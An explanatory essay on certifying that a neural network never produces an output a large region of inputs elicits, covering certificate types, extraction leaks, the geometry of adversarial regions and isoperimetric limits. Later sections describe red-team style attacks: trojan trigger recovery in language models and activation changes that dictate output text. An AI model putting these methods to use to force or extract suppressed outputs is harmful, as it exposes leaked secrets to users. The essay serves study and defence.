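# Can a model be certified never to produce an output that a large region of inputs elicits?

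## What a certificate of suppression claims, and what makes an eliciting region large

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a reply. Training sets the numbers inside it, often billions of them, and nobody writes down a rule for which input gives which output, so it is difficult to rule out a particular output. Companies want language models that never output a customer's email address, and carmakers want image classifiers that never mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. To prevent such outputs, developers retrain the model, filter its inputs or outputs, or build checks around it. Suppression is any change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to stop a given output.

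Testing is the usual way to check whether suppression worked, but it covers only the inputs somebody tried. A certificate is a proof that the model does not produce the output, or produces it with at most some stated probability, on a stated set of inputs, including untested ones. Researchers developed most of the mathematics on image classifiers, where they were worried about adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. The problem is harder for language models because the prompts that elicit an unwanted reply may be very numerous and look nothing alike. What anyone can prove depends on exactly what the certificate claims and on the size and shape of that set of prompts.

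### The access code

Suppose a software company uses a language model as a support assistant for its customers. The model's training data happened to include an internal access code ten tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write). The company wants the assistant never to output that code. Nobody can check every prompt, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10²²⁵ prompts of exactly 50 tokens.

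An eliciting input is a prompt on which the assistant produces the code. The eliciting region, E, is the set of all such prompts, whether they sit together or lie scattered. "Produces" needs a definition, though, because a language model only assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of the whole code c = c₁…c₁₀ after a prompt x is a product of ten of these:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c₁₀ | x, c₁…c₉)

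On the top-choice reading, x belongs to E if the assistant writes the code when it takes the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding). On the threshold reading, x belongs to E if p(c | x) exceeds a chosen threshold τ.

Greedy decoding can miss a text that sampling often produces. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, a passage from *The Great Gatsby* to continue. The true continuation had probability 0.143, so sampling reproduces it about one time in seven, but greedy decoding gives a slightly different text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) traces a similar case to a single position where the correct token ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead and never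 returned to the target text, which sampling produces 16.2% of the time.

If p(c | x) is above one half, each of its ten factors is also above one half, so every token of the code is the top choice and greedy decoding outputs the code. If p(c | x) is below one half, greedy decoding may output something else. A proof that greedy decoding never outputs the code is therefore compatible with an assistant that outputs it in 49% of its sampled replies to some prompt.

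Real attempts at suppression can succeed under greedy decoding and still fail under sampling. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) examined unlearning, which retrains a model to forget chosen material. One question asked for the new number of a bus route, 669. Three unlearned models answered with unrelated text under greedy decoding, but each gave the number in at least one of 64 sampled replies. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, since a model retrained without the material also gave 669 in its worst sample, and the question included the old number, 666. A lucky guess is much less plausible for a ten-token code, which is one of about 10⁴⁵ possibilities. But if p(c | x) is 0.001, a user who sends the same prompt a thousand times still has a 63% chance of seeing the code.

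A certificate also needs a definition of what counts as the output. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) allows any deterministic yes-or-no test on the finished reply. In its privacy experiments, a reply fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a bankrupt company's mail. For the access code, the test is an exact match of ten tokens, which keeps the mathematics simple but means that a certificate does not cover the code spelled backwards.

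Suppression also differs from robustness, the property that most of the older proofs concern. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes robustness as a formula requiring that, for every x in a chosen set and every x′ within a small distance of x, the network's top choice is the same at both. A text generator rarely needs that much. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) separate stability (no token of the reply changes) from validity (the reply never falls in a predefined harmful set). They study tampering with training data, but the distinction applies here too. The assistant can word its refusal in many ways without revealing the code, and a perfectly stable reply still fails if it is the code.

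### Three claims of different strength

Write X for the set of all inputs the system accepts, d for a distance between inputs, and D for a probability distribution over them. A certificate can then make one of three claims:

- Global: for every x in X, x ∉ E.
- Local, at a given input x₀: for every x with d(x, x₀) ≤ r, x ∉ E. The number r is the certified radius.
- Distributional: if x is a random draw from D, then Pr[x ∈ E] ≤ δ.

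On the threshold reading, the global claim becomes "for every x, p(c | x) ≤ τ". *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) calls this an atomic certificate and suggests how to choose τ. For example, a company that handles ten requests a second and can accept one failure a year needs a bound of roughly 10⁻⁹.

In the classifier literature, "global robustness" usually means something other than suppression of an output. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) uses the term for resistance to a given perturbation at every possible input, including meaningless noise. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) defines it over all pairs of inputs and adds a class for points that the network cannot certify. A classifier can have either property and still output "cat" on a vast part of its input space.

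A global certificate implies the other two, for any x₀, r and D, but neither of them implies a global certificate, as the access code example shows. Suppose retraining worked except on prompts that contain the three tokens "audit override nine" in a row, a phrase the company's engineers once used. E is then the set of prompts containing that phrase, so the global claim is false. Let distance be the number of tokens changed.

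The prompt "How do I reset my password?" contains none of the three tokens. Completing the phrase takes three changes, so a local certificate holds there at radius 2 but fails at radius 3. For "What does audit override mean?", one change is enough, so a local certificate fails even at radius 1.

Let D be the uniform distribution over 50-token prompts. The phrase can start at 48 positions, so the chance that a random prompt contains it is at most 48 / 32,000³, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹². A distributional certificate with δ = 10⁻¹¹ therefore holds, though the local one at "What does audit override mean?" does not. A local certificate can also hold where a distributional one fails. If the phrase appears on a public forum and one customer prompt in a hundred then contains it, δ for real traffic is at least 0.01, but the radius-2 certificate at the password question still holds.

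So a distributional certificate is only as useful as its distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study Pr[M(x) = t], the probability that a model M's top choice on a random input x is the token t, for target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They care about such small probabilities because the input distribution can shift, especially under attack. Their test distributions draw each token independently, which is convenient but unlike real traffic. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add that a rare event becomes nearly certain with enough use. At δ = 10⁻⁹, a billion independent prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one eliciting input.

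A proof based on random samples also has a confidence level. For example, a specification in *Lumos* (2025) requires replies to be safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts, and the evaluator reports an interval for that probability at, say, 95% confidence. The 95% describes how reliable the sampling procedure is, not how often the model fails. Wadhwa and colleagues found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy distribution led each of five open-weight models to output a leaked address more than one time in ten. Here τ is the one-in-ten threshold, which applies to each prompt separately, and 42% is a lower bound on the share of prompts in the distribution that exceed it.

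Local certificates depend just as heavily on the choice of d. Three distances matter most:

- Euclidean distance, the square root of Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², for inputs that are lists of numbers, such as the pixels of an image.
- The largest single change, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. If every one of an image's 3,072 numbers moves by 0.01, this distance is 0.01 and the Euclidean one is about 0.55.
- The number of tokens changed, for text. Hamming distance counts substitutions only. Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, also allows insertions and deletions, and it can be far smaller: put a new token at the front of a 50-token prompt and drop the last one, and the Levenshtein distance is at most 2 while the Hamming distance may be 50.

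### Which object the proof is about, and what a missing proof means

Suppose the company puts a filter in front of the assistant that rejects any prompt containing "audit override nine". The system as a whole now has an empty eliciting region, but the model inside has the same one as before, and anyone who obtains the weights can use it. Wadhwa and colleagues make this point about openly released models, whose users can remove the guardrails. Certificates differ in whether they cover the model itself or only the system built around it. The theorem of Emde and colleagues bounds a wrapped system, which checks each reply of a general model against a small guide model, and leaves the general model's own probabilities unchanged. Randomized smoothing likewise certifies a vote over a base model's outputs on perturbed copies of the input, and gives no guarantee for the base model itself. This is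 not a defect if customers only ever use the wrapped system, but it does mean that saying "the model has a certificate" can be misleading.

A proof attempt can also end with neither a proof nor a counterexample, for instance because the verifier ran out of time, and then it has established nothing either way. In the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, programs try to prove or refute stated properties of networks. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. If two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that the organisers can run. For the access code, that input would be a prompt that makes the model output the code.

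A large share of cases can remain undecided. Wadhwa and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a prompt passes their test. A prompt is risky once the upper bound drops below 0.9, safe once the lower bound reaches 0.9, and open otherwise. On 300 prompts that invite insecure code, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, had 103 risky prompts, 54 safe ones and 143 open ones. Some methods can deliver only one kind of verdict. The search procedure of Cooper and colleagues, for example, gives a lower bound on the probability of a leak, so it can prove that a model leaks but not that it doesn't.

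A smaller complication is that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while hardware rounds them. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer let such a counterexample overturn a proof, but Ladner and colleagues concede that inputs extremely close to a boundary may still fall on either side of it, depending on the details of execution.

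### Three senses of "large"

The measure of an eliciting region is the share of a named distribution that falls in it. A distributional certificate bounds this number. Measures of interest are often tiny, and much of the mathematics converts them into standard deviations using the normal distribution function Φ. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at or below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(−4) ≈ 0.00003 and Φ(−6) ≈ 10⁻⁹. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to z.

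A region's dimension is the number of independent directions in which it extends, and its codimension is the number of directions left over. A sheet of paper in a room has dimension two and codimension one. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) studied the regions formed by all the inputs to which a classifier gives a class with probability above a threshold. For images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs consisting of 3,072 numbers each, these regions had an effective dimension above 3,000. The dimension is called effective because a direction counts for less if the region is short in it compared with the distance from which one looks.

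Dispersion is how widely the eliciting inputs are spread among other inputs. A natural measure is the distance from a typical input to the nearest eliciting one.

In high dimensions, a region can be large by one of these measures and tiny by another. Suppose the input space is the unit ball in 100 dimensions, with the uniform distribution, and the region is the ball of radius 0.9 around the same centre. The region has full dimension because it extends in all 100 directions. As the lecture notes *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* explain, shrinking a set by a factor 1 − ε in d dimensions multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)ᵈ, so the region fills only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of the unit ball. Half of the unit ball's volume lies more than 0.993 from the centre, yet no point in the ball is further than 0.1 from the region.

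Two other regions in the same space, a flat slice through the centre and a ball of radius 0.1, show the contrast more clearly.

| Region | Directions it extends in | Share of the volume | Median distance from a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.9 | 100 | 0.003% | 0.09 |
| Flat slice through the centre | 99 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Ball of radius 0.1 | 100 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.89 |

Although the slice has no volume, a random point is typically closer to it than to the ball of radius 0.9. The smallest ball is far from nearly every point, even though it has full dimension.

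Text has no volume in this sense, but the same questions apply to the phrase "audit override nine". More than 10²¹¹ prompts of 50 tokens contain it, but they make up at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹² of all prompts of that length. Putting the phrase at a fixed position sets three tokens and leaves the other 47 free, which is the closest analogue to a codimension of three. Every 50-token prompt is at most three substitutions away from one that elicits the code.

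## Measuring the dimension of an eliciting region

Nobody can list the inputs in an eliciting region, so researchers estimate its dimension by searching. They start from an ordinary input, search only in certain directions, and record whether they find an input that elicits the output. If the search succeeds with very few directions, the region must extend in most of the others. The methods differ in how they pick the directions and how far they search. These choices explain much of the spread in published estimates for image classifiers, which range from about 15 dimensions to more than 3,000.

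### Counting directions around one input

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that is high when the network answers wrongly. For a given image, the gradient g of the loss is the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, so changing the image along g is the obvious way to make a classifier fail. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many directions, all at right angles to one another, would make a classifier fail.

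Suppose a change r to the image may have Euclidean length at most ε, and must raise the loss by at least γ. If the loss rises in a straight line, r succeeds when r·g ≥ γ. Now take k successful changes at right angles to one another. Each accounts for at least (γ/ε)² of the squared length of g, and by Pythagoras' theorem these shares cannot add up to more than ‖g‖². So k is at most (ε‖g‖/γ)². Tilting k perpendicular vectors until they all make the same angle with g reaches this limit. Writing α = γ/(ε‖g‖) and D for the dimension of the input space, the number of directions is

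k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, D)

The paper prints the ratio α inverted, but its own conditions give this form. For example, an α of 0.15 allows 44 directions, and doubling ε quadruples that number.

A real network's loss is curved, so Tramèr and colleagues tried several values of γ and counted only the changes that fooled the network. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and set ε to 5. A simple fully connected network had 44.28 such directions per image on average, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. Random mixtures of these directions fooled it 99% of the time, so it misclassifies nearly all of the region they span. On average, 24.87 of the directions also fooled a second, deeper network. For convolutional networks, which are designed for images, the two averages were 15.18 and 2.24.

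A length of 5 is large on MNIST, where a step of about 4 towards the nearest digit of another class is enough to change a basic linear classifier's answer.

The formula also shows why 44 is only a lower limit on the region's dimension. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance δ from the image, with every point beyond it an error. The region then extends in all 784 directions, but the formula gives only (ε/δ)² of them. In this case, a count of 44 means that the search could go between six and seven times as far as the boundary.

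Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the shape of the boundary instead of assuming it was flat. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, they searched for the nearest input with a different label, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions, a limit set by the computation required. They also sampled random directions in between. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of directions, with most of the growth in the first few. These distances cover only the sampled directions in which the search met the boundary before pixel values left their permitted range. In some tests on an ordinary network, that was as few as 40% of the directions.

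Their comparison of training methods is more relevant to suppression. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, pushed the boundary further away and flattened it, and had much more effect than the choice of architecture. But all 50 directions still led to errors. The main difference was that the required changes became visible to a person at about the 20th direction, while for the ordinary network they were still hard to see at the 50th.

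### Searching in random directions

In these experiments the search could choose its directions. An attacker who controls only some of the inputs, such as one sensor out of several, can search only the directions those inputs allow. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues modelled this by drawing a random set of directions for each image, searching only within that set, and limiting the size of the change to ε. They used images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose images each contained 150,528 numbers at the size they used.

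Success rates dropped much only when the search had fewer than about 10% of the dimensions. With d directions out of D, the success rate depended almost entirely on one quantity:

ε × (d/D)^(1/q)

Here q is 2 if ε limits the Euclidean length of the change, and 1 if it limits the largest change to any single number. A search restricted to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs an ε ten times as large in the first case, or a hundred times as large in the second, to do as well as an unrestricted search.

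The Euclidean rule follows from a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b. The shortest step from x to the decision boundary has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. If the step must stay within d random directions, only the part of w in those directions affects f. On average that part has a fraction d/D of w's squared length, so the shortest step becomes about √(D/d) times as long. The rule's good fit on deep networks suggests that they behave almost linearly near ordinary images.

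*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) proves that the same square root applies to a language model's internal states. Projecting onto k random directions out of d keeps √(k/d) of a margin between states. The paper confirms this on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, but one specially chosen set of directions kept far more of the margin than a random set of the same size. Godfrey and colleagues likewise warn that their results are for random directions, and that a well-chosen set can help an attacker much more.

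### Random cutting planes

Fort and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 result appeared above, asked a more purely geometrical question, with no limit on distance. In a space of D dimensions, two flat sets of dimensions d_A and d_B generally meet if

d_A + d_B ≥ D

and otherwise generally miss. Two lines in a room usually pass each other, but a line usually hits an infinite sheet, because 1 + 2 = 3. So if random planes of dimension d reliably hit a region, its dimension is at least D − d, and the smallest d that works is an estimate of its codimension.

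To find that d, they proceed as follows:

1. Take a training image X₀ from a class other than the target class, and draw d random perpendicular directions.
2. Starting at X₀ and moving only in those directions, search for an input to which the network gives the target class a high probability.
3. Repeat this ten times for each d, with new images and directions, and fit a curve to the probabilities reached. The estimated codimension, d*, is the d at which the curve crosses 50%.

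Class regions are not flat, so the intersection rule needs a version for other shapes. Imagine standing at X₀ and looking at the silhouette S that the region casts on the surrounding sky, a sphere of radius 1. The Gaussian width of S measures how far it stretches in a typical direction:

w(S) = E[max over x in S of g·x]

Here g is a random vector with D independent standard normal coordinates, not a gradient. A single point has width 0, the whole sphere has width about √D, and the silhouette of an n-dimensional flat set through X₀ has width about √n. The squared width therefore behaves like a dimension, and Fort and colleagues define the effective dimension as w(S)².

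Gordon's theorem, which the mathematician Yehoram Gordon published in 1988, connects the width to random planes. In slightly simplified form, if a random d-dimensional plane passes through X₀ and w(S) is less than √(D − d), then

Pr[the plane misses S] ≥ 1 − 3.5 × exp(−(√(D − d) − w(S))² / 18)

The theorem implies that a random plane almost certainly misses a region whose effective dimension is well below D − d, but it doesn't guarantee that a plane will hit any region. Fort and colleagues put the threshold for hits where the guarantee of a miss stops applying, which agrees with the exact rule for flat sets.

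The effective dimension depends on the point from which it is measured. A solid ball in 3,072 dimensions extends in every direction, but from ten radii away the squared width of its silhouette is only about 3,072 × 0.1², or 31. Fort and colleagues combine results from many starting images to reduce this dependence.

For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, d* was below 72, which gives an estimated dimension of more than 3,000 out of 3,072. A round silhouette with an effective dimension of 3,000 would reach 81 degrees from its centre in every direction, and one that reached 90 degrees would cover half the sky. Three standard estimates of the dimension of a single class of photographs are far lower, at about 98, 260 and 4.5. So the inputs that a network confidently labels "cat" include far more than images that look like cats.

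Training on more images raised the dimension of the class regions. Training on shuffled labels lowered it, as did averaging the outputs of several networks. For small groups of networks, the codimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. If one network had a codimension of 30, five averaged together would have about 150, which still leaves more than 2,900 dimensions.

Ten classes must share the whole input space, so it is not very surprising that each occupies a large region. An output that developers have tried to train away may occupy a much smaller one, but Fort and colleagues did not test that case.

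### Scattered and bounded regions

Flat sets and single silhouettes poorly describe a region made up of many separate pieces. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the codimension of any set as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set with probability one. The paper develops this definition for sets of network weights, but the mathematics is the same for inputs.

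The codimension of a union of pieces is provably no larger than that of its largest-dimensional piece. If all the pieces are flat, the two are equal, so adding any number of lower-dimensional flat pieces doesn't change the result. A low measured codimension may therefore reflect one high-dimensional piece and give no information about the rest. Curved or bounded pieces can have a lower codimension together than any of them has alone. For example, if small balls are placed on an infinite regular grid, a random plane often misses a given ball, but almost every line eventually passes through some ball, so the whole grid has codimension 1.

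Araya and colleagues prove that every bounded set has full codimension under this definition. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so this includes every set of valid images. They suggest looser versions, such as accepting planes that hit the set with probability 1 − ε, or thickening the set slightly before testing. Cutting-plane experiments in effect measure a looser version. Their results depend on the chosen threshold (Fort and colleagues also use 25% and 75%) and on how good the search is.

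### Why restricting an adversary to a few directions gives little protection

Suppose a system's designers let an outsider change an image only along 100 random directions out of 3,072. If the class they want to rule out has a codimension below 72, a random 100-dimensional plane will usually still reach it. The restriction does make the required change larger, by a factor of about 5.5 under the Euclidean rule of Godfrey and colleagues. That matters only if something else in the system limits the size of changes.

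A plane that misses the region may still come close to it. For two random flat sets whose dimensions d_A and d_B sum to less than D, Fort and colleagues derive an expected gap proportional to √(D − d_A − d_B)/√D. If the region has codimension 72, increasing the plane's dimension from 1 to 50 shrinks the expected gap by almost half.

### Larger images

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested how the required change depends on the size of the input. They used three sets of pictures: vegetable seeds, food, and the output of ten AI image generators. They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which keeps the content the same while the number of input values varies from 12,288 to 480,000. For each set and size, they trained networks combining four architectures with four training or defence methods, then attacked all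 192 networks.

They measure robustness by the mean squared change per pixel value that is enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, this value for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and over 20 for AI-generated images. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension rises.

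That is true of the average change per pixel, but most local certificates use a distance that adds up over all the pixels. Multiplying the mean squared change by the number of inputs and taking the square root gives the Euclidean distance, and here the trend reverses:

| Pictures | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Euclidean distance, 64 pixels | Euclidean distance, 400 pixels |
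|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The reversal did not occur for an undefended ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the AI-generated pictures, where the Euclidean distance fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Larger images do not reliably reduce the Euclidean distance to an error, though they do allow the change to be spread more thinly across pixels.

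Suppression concerns one particular output, so the change needed to force a chosen class matters more here than the change needed to cause an error of any kind. On images 400 pixels a side, forcing a chosen class took on average 2.3 to 3.9 times the mean squared change needed to cause any error, which is 1.5 to 2 times the distance. For the hardest class to reach, the distance was at most about 2.5 times as great. In practice, every target class was reachable from every starting class.

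The study also tested a popular explanation for such errors, concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional distributions most points lie close to any large set. Proofs that use it to show that errors are inevitable typically assume that the images of a class are spread fairly evenly over the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around each class and found volumes of about e^(−λn), where n is the number of inputs. For seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. The exact values are rough because fitting the boxes required at least 30,000 altered copies of the original pictures per class. For classes this compact, the best-known proof no longer guarantees errors, yet the networks became more vulnerable. The study does not settle whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the way real images are distributed, or the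 design of the networks.

### Language models

A prompt cannot change by a small amount, as a pixel can. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) avoids this difficulty by working on activations, the lists of numbers that a language model first converts each token into. Setting these numbers freely is much like changing the pixels of an image. Setting activations directly is possible in some systems that feed images or retrieved documents to a language model as activations instead of text.

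The result is a simple law for the longest text that such a person can dictate word for word, with a 50% success rate:

t_max = κfa/n

Here a is the number of input tokens whose activations the person controls, f is the fraction of each token's activations that they can change, and n is the number of different contexts in which the same change has to work, each with its own target text. Fort fitted κ, a constant that depends on the model, for eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open research models, κ was about 128, so the activations of a single input token were enough to dictate about 128 output tokens.

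Fort explains κ by counting bits. In the smallest Pythia model, one input token has 512 activations of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. The model's κ is 24.2, and picking one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so these 8,192 bits control about 378 bits of output, a ratio of 22 to 1. The ratio stayed between about 15 and 25 across the Pythia family, but it was 27 and 29 for two models outside that family and 49 for a third. "Roughly constant" therefore describes the ratio within the Pythia family better than it does across language models in general.

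The fraction f matters most for suppression. Fort randomly chose which activations to leave free, so this is a language-model version of the random-directions experiments. Even when only an eighth of one token's activations are free, the law predicts control of about 16 output tokens in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, more than the ten-token access code requires.

Ordinary prompts give much less control. In the smallest Pythia model, Fort needed about eight freely chosen input tokens to control each output token, in tests with outputs of up to four tokens. If the same rate held for longer outputs, a ten-token code would take about 80 input tokens, and any further tokens in the prompt would be largely free to vary. The 80 tokens are a rough analogue of codimension.

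Fort's models had no suppression, the targets were random tokens, and the changes to activations could be of any size. The largest model was tiny by today's standards. So the law describes how much control activation changes give over a small, unprotected model. Fort suspects that adversarial training would change the ratio.

A simple count supports the same conclusion. There are about 10²²⁵ prompts of 50 tokens but only 10⁴⁵ outputs of ten tokens. Under greedy decoding each prompt leads to one output, so the average ten-token output has about 10¹⁸⁰ prompts that elicit it. A particular output can still have none, and successfully suppressing the access code would make it one of those outputs.

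### Triggers that nobody planted

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 gives some idea of what an eliciting region looks like in text. Its models contained hidden triggers, phrases that make a model produce a particular unwanted string. Participants received the models and the strings, and had to recover the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its best run, on Pythia models, scored 0.987 out of 1 for eliciting the strings but only 0.167 for resemblance to the true triggers, compared with 0.14 for random guessing.

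So the search could make the models produce nearly all the strings, mostly with phrases nobody had planted. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, call these phrases unintended triggers and report that they are hard to tell from the planted ones. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, added a verification stage to address the same problem. It uses reworded prompts and other changes to separate planted triggers from strings that merely behave like them.

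These results don't give the number of unintended triggers or their share of all prompts. Training a model to produce a string may also create more triggers for it than an ordinary model would have. Even so, a company that blocks "audit override nine", the phrase its engineers know about, may have blocked only one of many phrases that elicit the code.

### What a search cannot establish

Like Cooper and colleagues' search for leaked text, these methods can prove that an output is reachable but never that it isn't. Their errors therefore run in one direction, because a weak search makes the codimension look larger than it is, and the true dimension may be higher than the estimate. If d* rises from 70 to 3,000 after suppression, the developer has shown that the output is harder to find, which is useful to know but doesn't certify that the model will never produce it.

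High dimension doesn't imply high measure, as the ball of radius 0.9 showed, and neither does a low codimension measured with random planes. For example, under the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the region where the first coordinate is above 6 has measure Φ(−6), or about one in a billion, so random sampling would almost never find it. But almost every straight line crosses it, which gives it a codimension of 1. A line from the centre of the distribution in a random direction typically runs several hundred units before it reaches the region, while the shortest route is 6 units long.

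## How the measure of a region limits its distance from ordinary inputs

A random line almost always crosses a region of codimension 1, but the crossing may be several hundred units from the starting point. The region's measure gives a firmer limit on distance. If the region contains a known share of a suitable distribution, an isoperimetric inequality gives an upper bound on its distance from typical inputs drawn from that distribution.

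These inequalities generalise the fact that, of all plane shapes with a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. When a shape expands by a thin margin on every side, its area grows at a rate equal to its perimeter, so a circle's area grows the least. In high dimensions, even the shape that grows the least gains a great deal of measure, which is why a region with a small measure can be close to almost every typical input.

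### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Start from one input x₀, such as a photograph, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n numbers. Let μ be the measure of the eliciting region E under this distribution, which is the share of noisy copies that elicit the output. For a random noisy copy x and any Euclidean distance r,

Pr[d(x, E) ≤ r] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved this inequality in 1974, and Christer Borell proved it in 1975. It holds for a region of any shape and does not depend on the dimension n. Setting the right-hand side to one half shows that the median distance from the noisy copies to the region is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is 2.33σ for μ = 0.01.

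A half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, reaches this limit exactly. Suppose E is the set of images whose first number exceeds the original image's first number by more than t. Then μ = Φ(−t/σ), and a noisy copy lies within r of E when its first number exceeds the original's by at least t − r. The share of such copies is Φ((r − t)/σ), which equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ).

Regions of other shapes are closer to the typical noisy copy than a half-space of the same measure. For example, with σ = 1 and 3,072 dimensions, a copy's distance from x₀ is about 55.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.71. A ball around x₀ that contains 1% of the copies therefore has a radius of about 53.8, and half of the copies lie within 1.64 of it. The median copy is 2.33 away from the half-space with the same measure.

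The proof that no shape does better than a half-space uses a result about spheres. If we pick a random point on a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions and keep only n of its coordinates, those coordinates become independent standard normal numbers as N grows. Each region E then corresponds to the set of points on the sphere whose kept coordinates lie in E, and a half-space corresponds to a round cap. Paul Lévy had shown that, among sets with a given area on a sphere, a cap has the smallest neighbourhood. Dropping coordinates never increases a distance, so the neighbourhood of E must have at least the measure of the neighbourhood of a half-space with the same measure as E.

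### A ceiling on certification

A local certificate with radius r can be correct at x only if no eliciting input lies within r of x. So, whatever the method, the share of noisy copies at which a correct certificate of radius r can exist is at most

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(μ) − r/σ)

For σ = 1, the ceiling is as follows:

| Measure of the region | r = 1 | r = 2.33 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32% | 4% | 0.03% |
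| 0.01 | 91% | 50% | 5% |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99% | 77% |

These radii are much smaller than the typical length of the noise, σ√n. With σ = 1, that length is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of 150,528 numbers. If 1% of noisy copies elicit the output, half of all noisy copies are within 2.33 of one that does, even though the noise has moved each copy about 55 or 388 from the original.

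Reducing the region's measure raises the limit on the median distance only slowly. The limit is 2.33 for a measure of one in a hundred, 4.75 for one in a million, and 6.0 for one in a billion.

The ceiling applies to noisy copies of x₀, not to x₀ itself, which is very atypical of its own noise distribution. Suppose the eliciting region is everything more than 57 units from x₀. In 3,072 dimensions, this region has a measure of about 1% and typical noisy copies are close to it, but a certificate at x₀ could have a radius of 57.

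### Scattered regions are closer still

A half-space is the best case for a developer, and splitting it up puts more noisy copies near the region. With σ = 1, a measure of 0.01 can be split into two opposite half-spaces of 0.005 each. Each boundary is then 2.58 from the centre instead of 2.33, but a noisy copy can be near either one. The share of copies within 2.33 of the nearer half-space is 2Φ(−2.58 + 2.33), or 80%, compared with 50% for a single half-space of measure 0.01.

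If the region consists of 100 half-spaces in perpendicular directions with the same total measure, 99.98% of copies lie within 2.33 of the region and the median distance drops to 1.26. Random sampling would not distinguish the three cases, because about one sample in a hundred elicits the output in each.

### Measurements on image classifiers

Real eliciting regions could be as compact as the half-space, much more scattered, or anything in between. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) measured where the errors of image classifiers fall. Their region is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, assuming that noise doesn't change an image's correct label. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and one trained on noisy images, and two ImageNet networks, one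 with ordinary training and one trained on noisy images.

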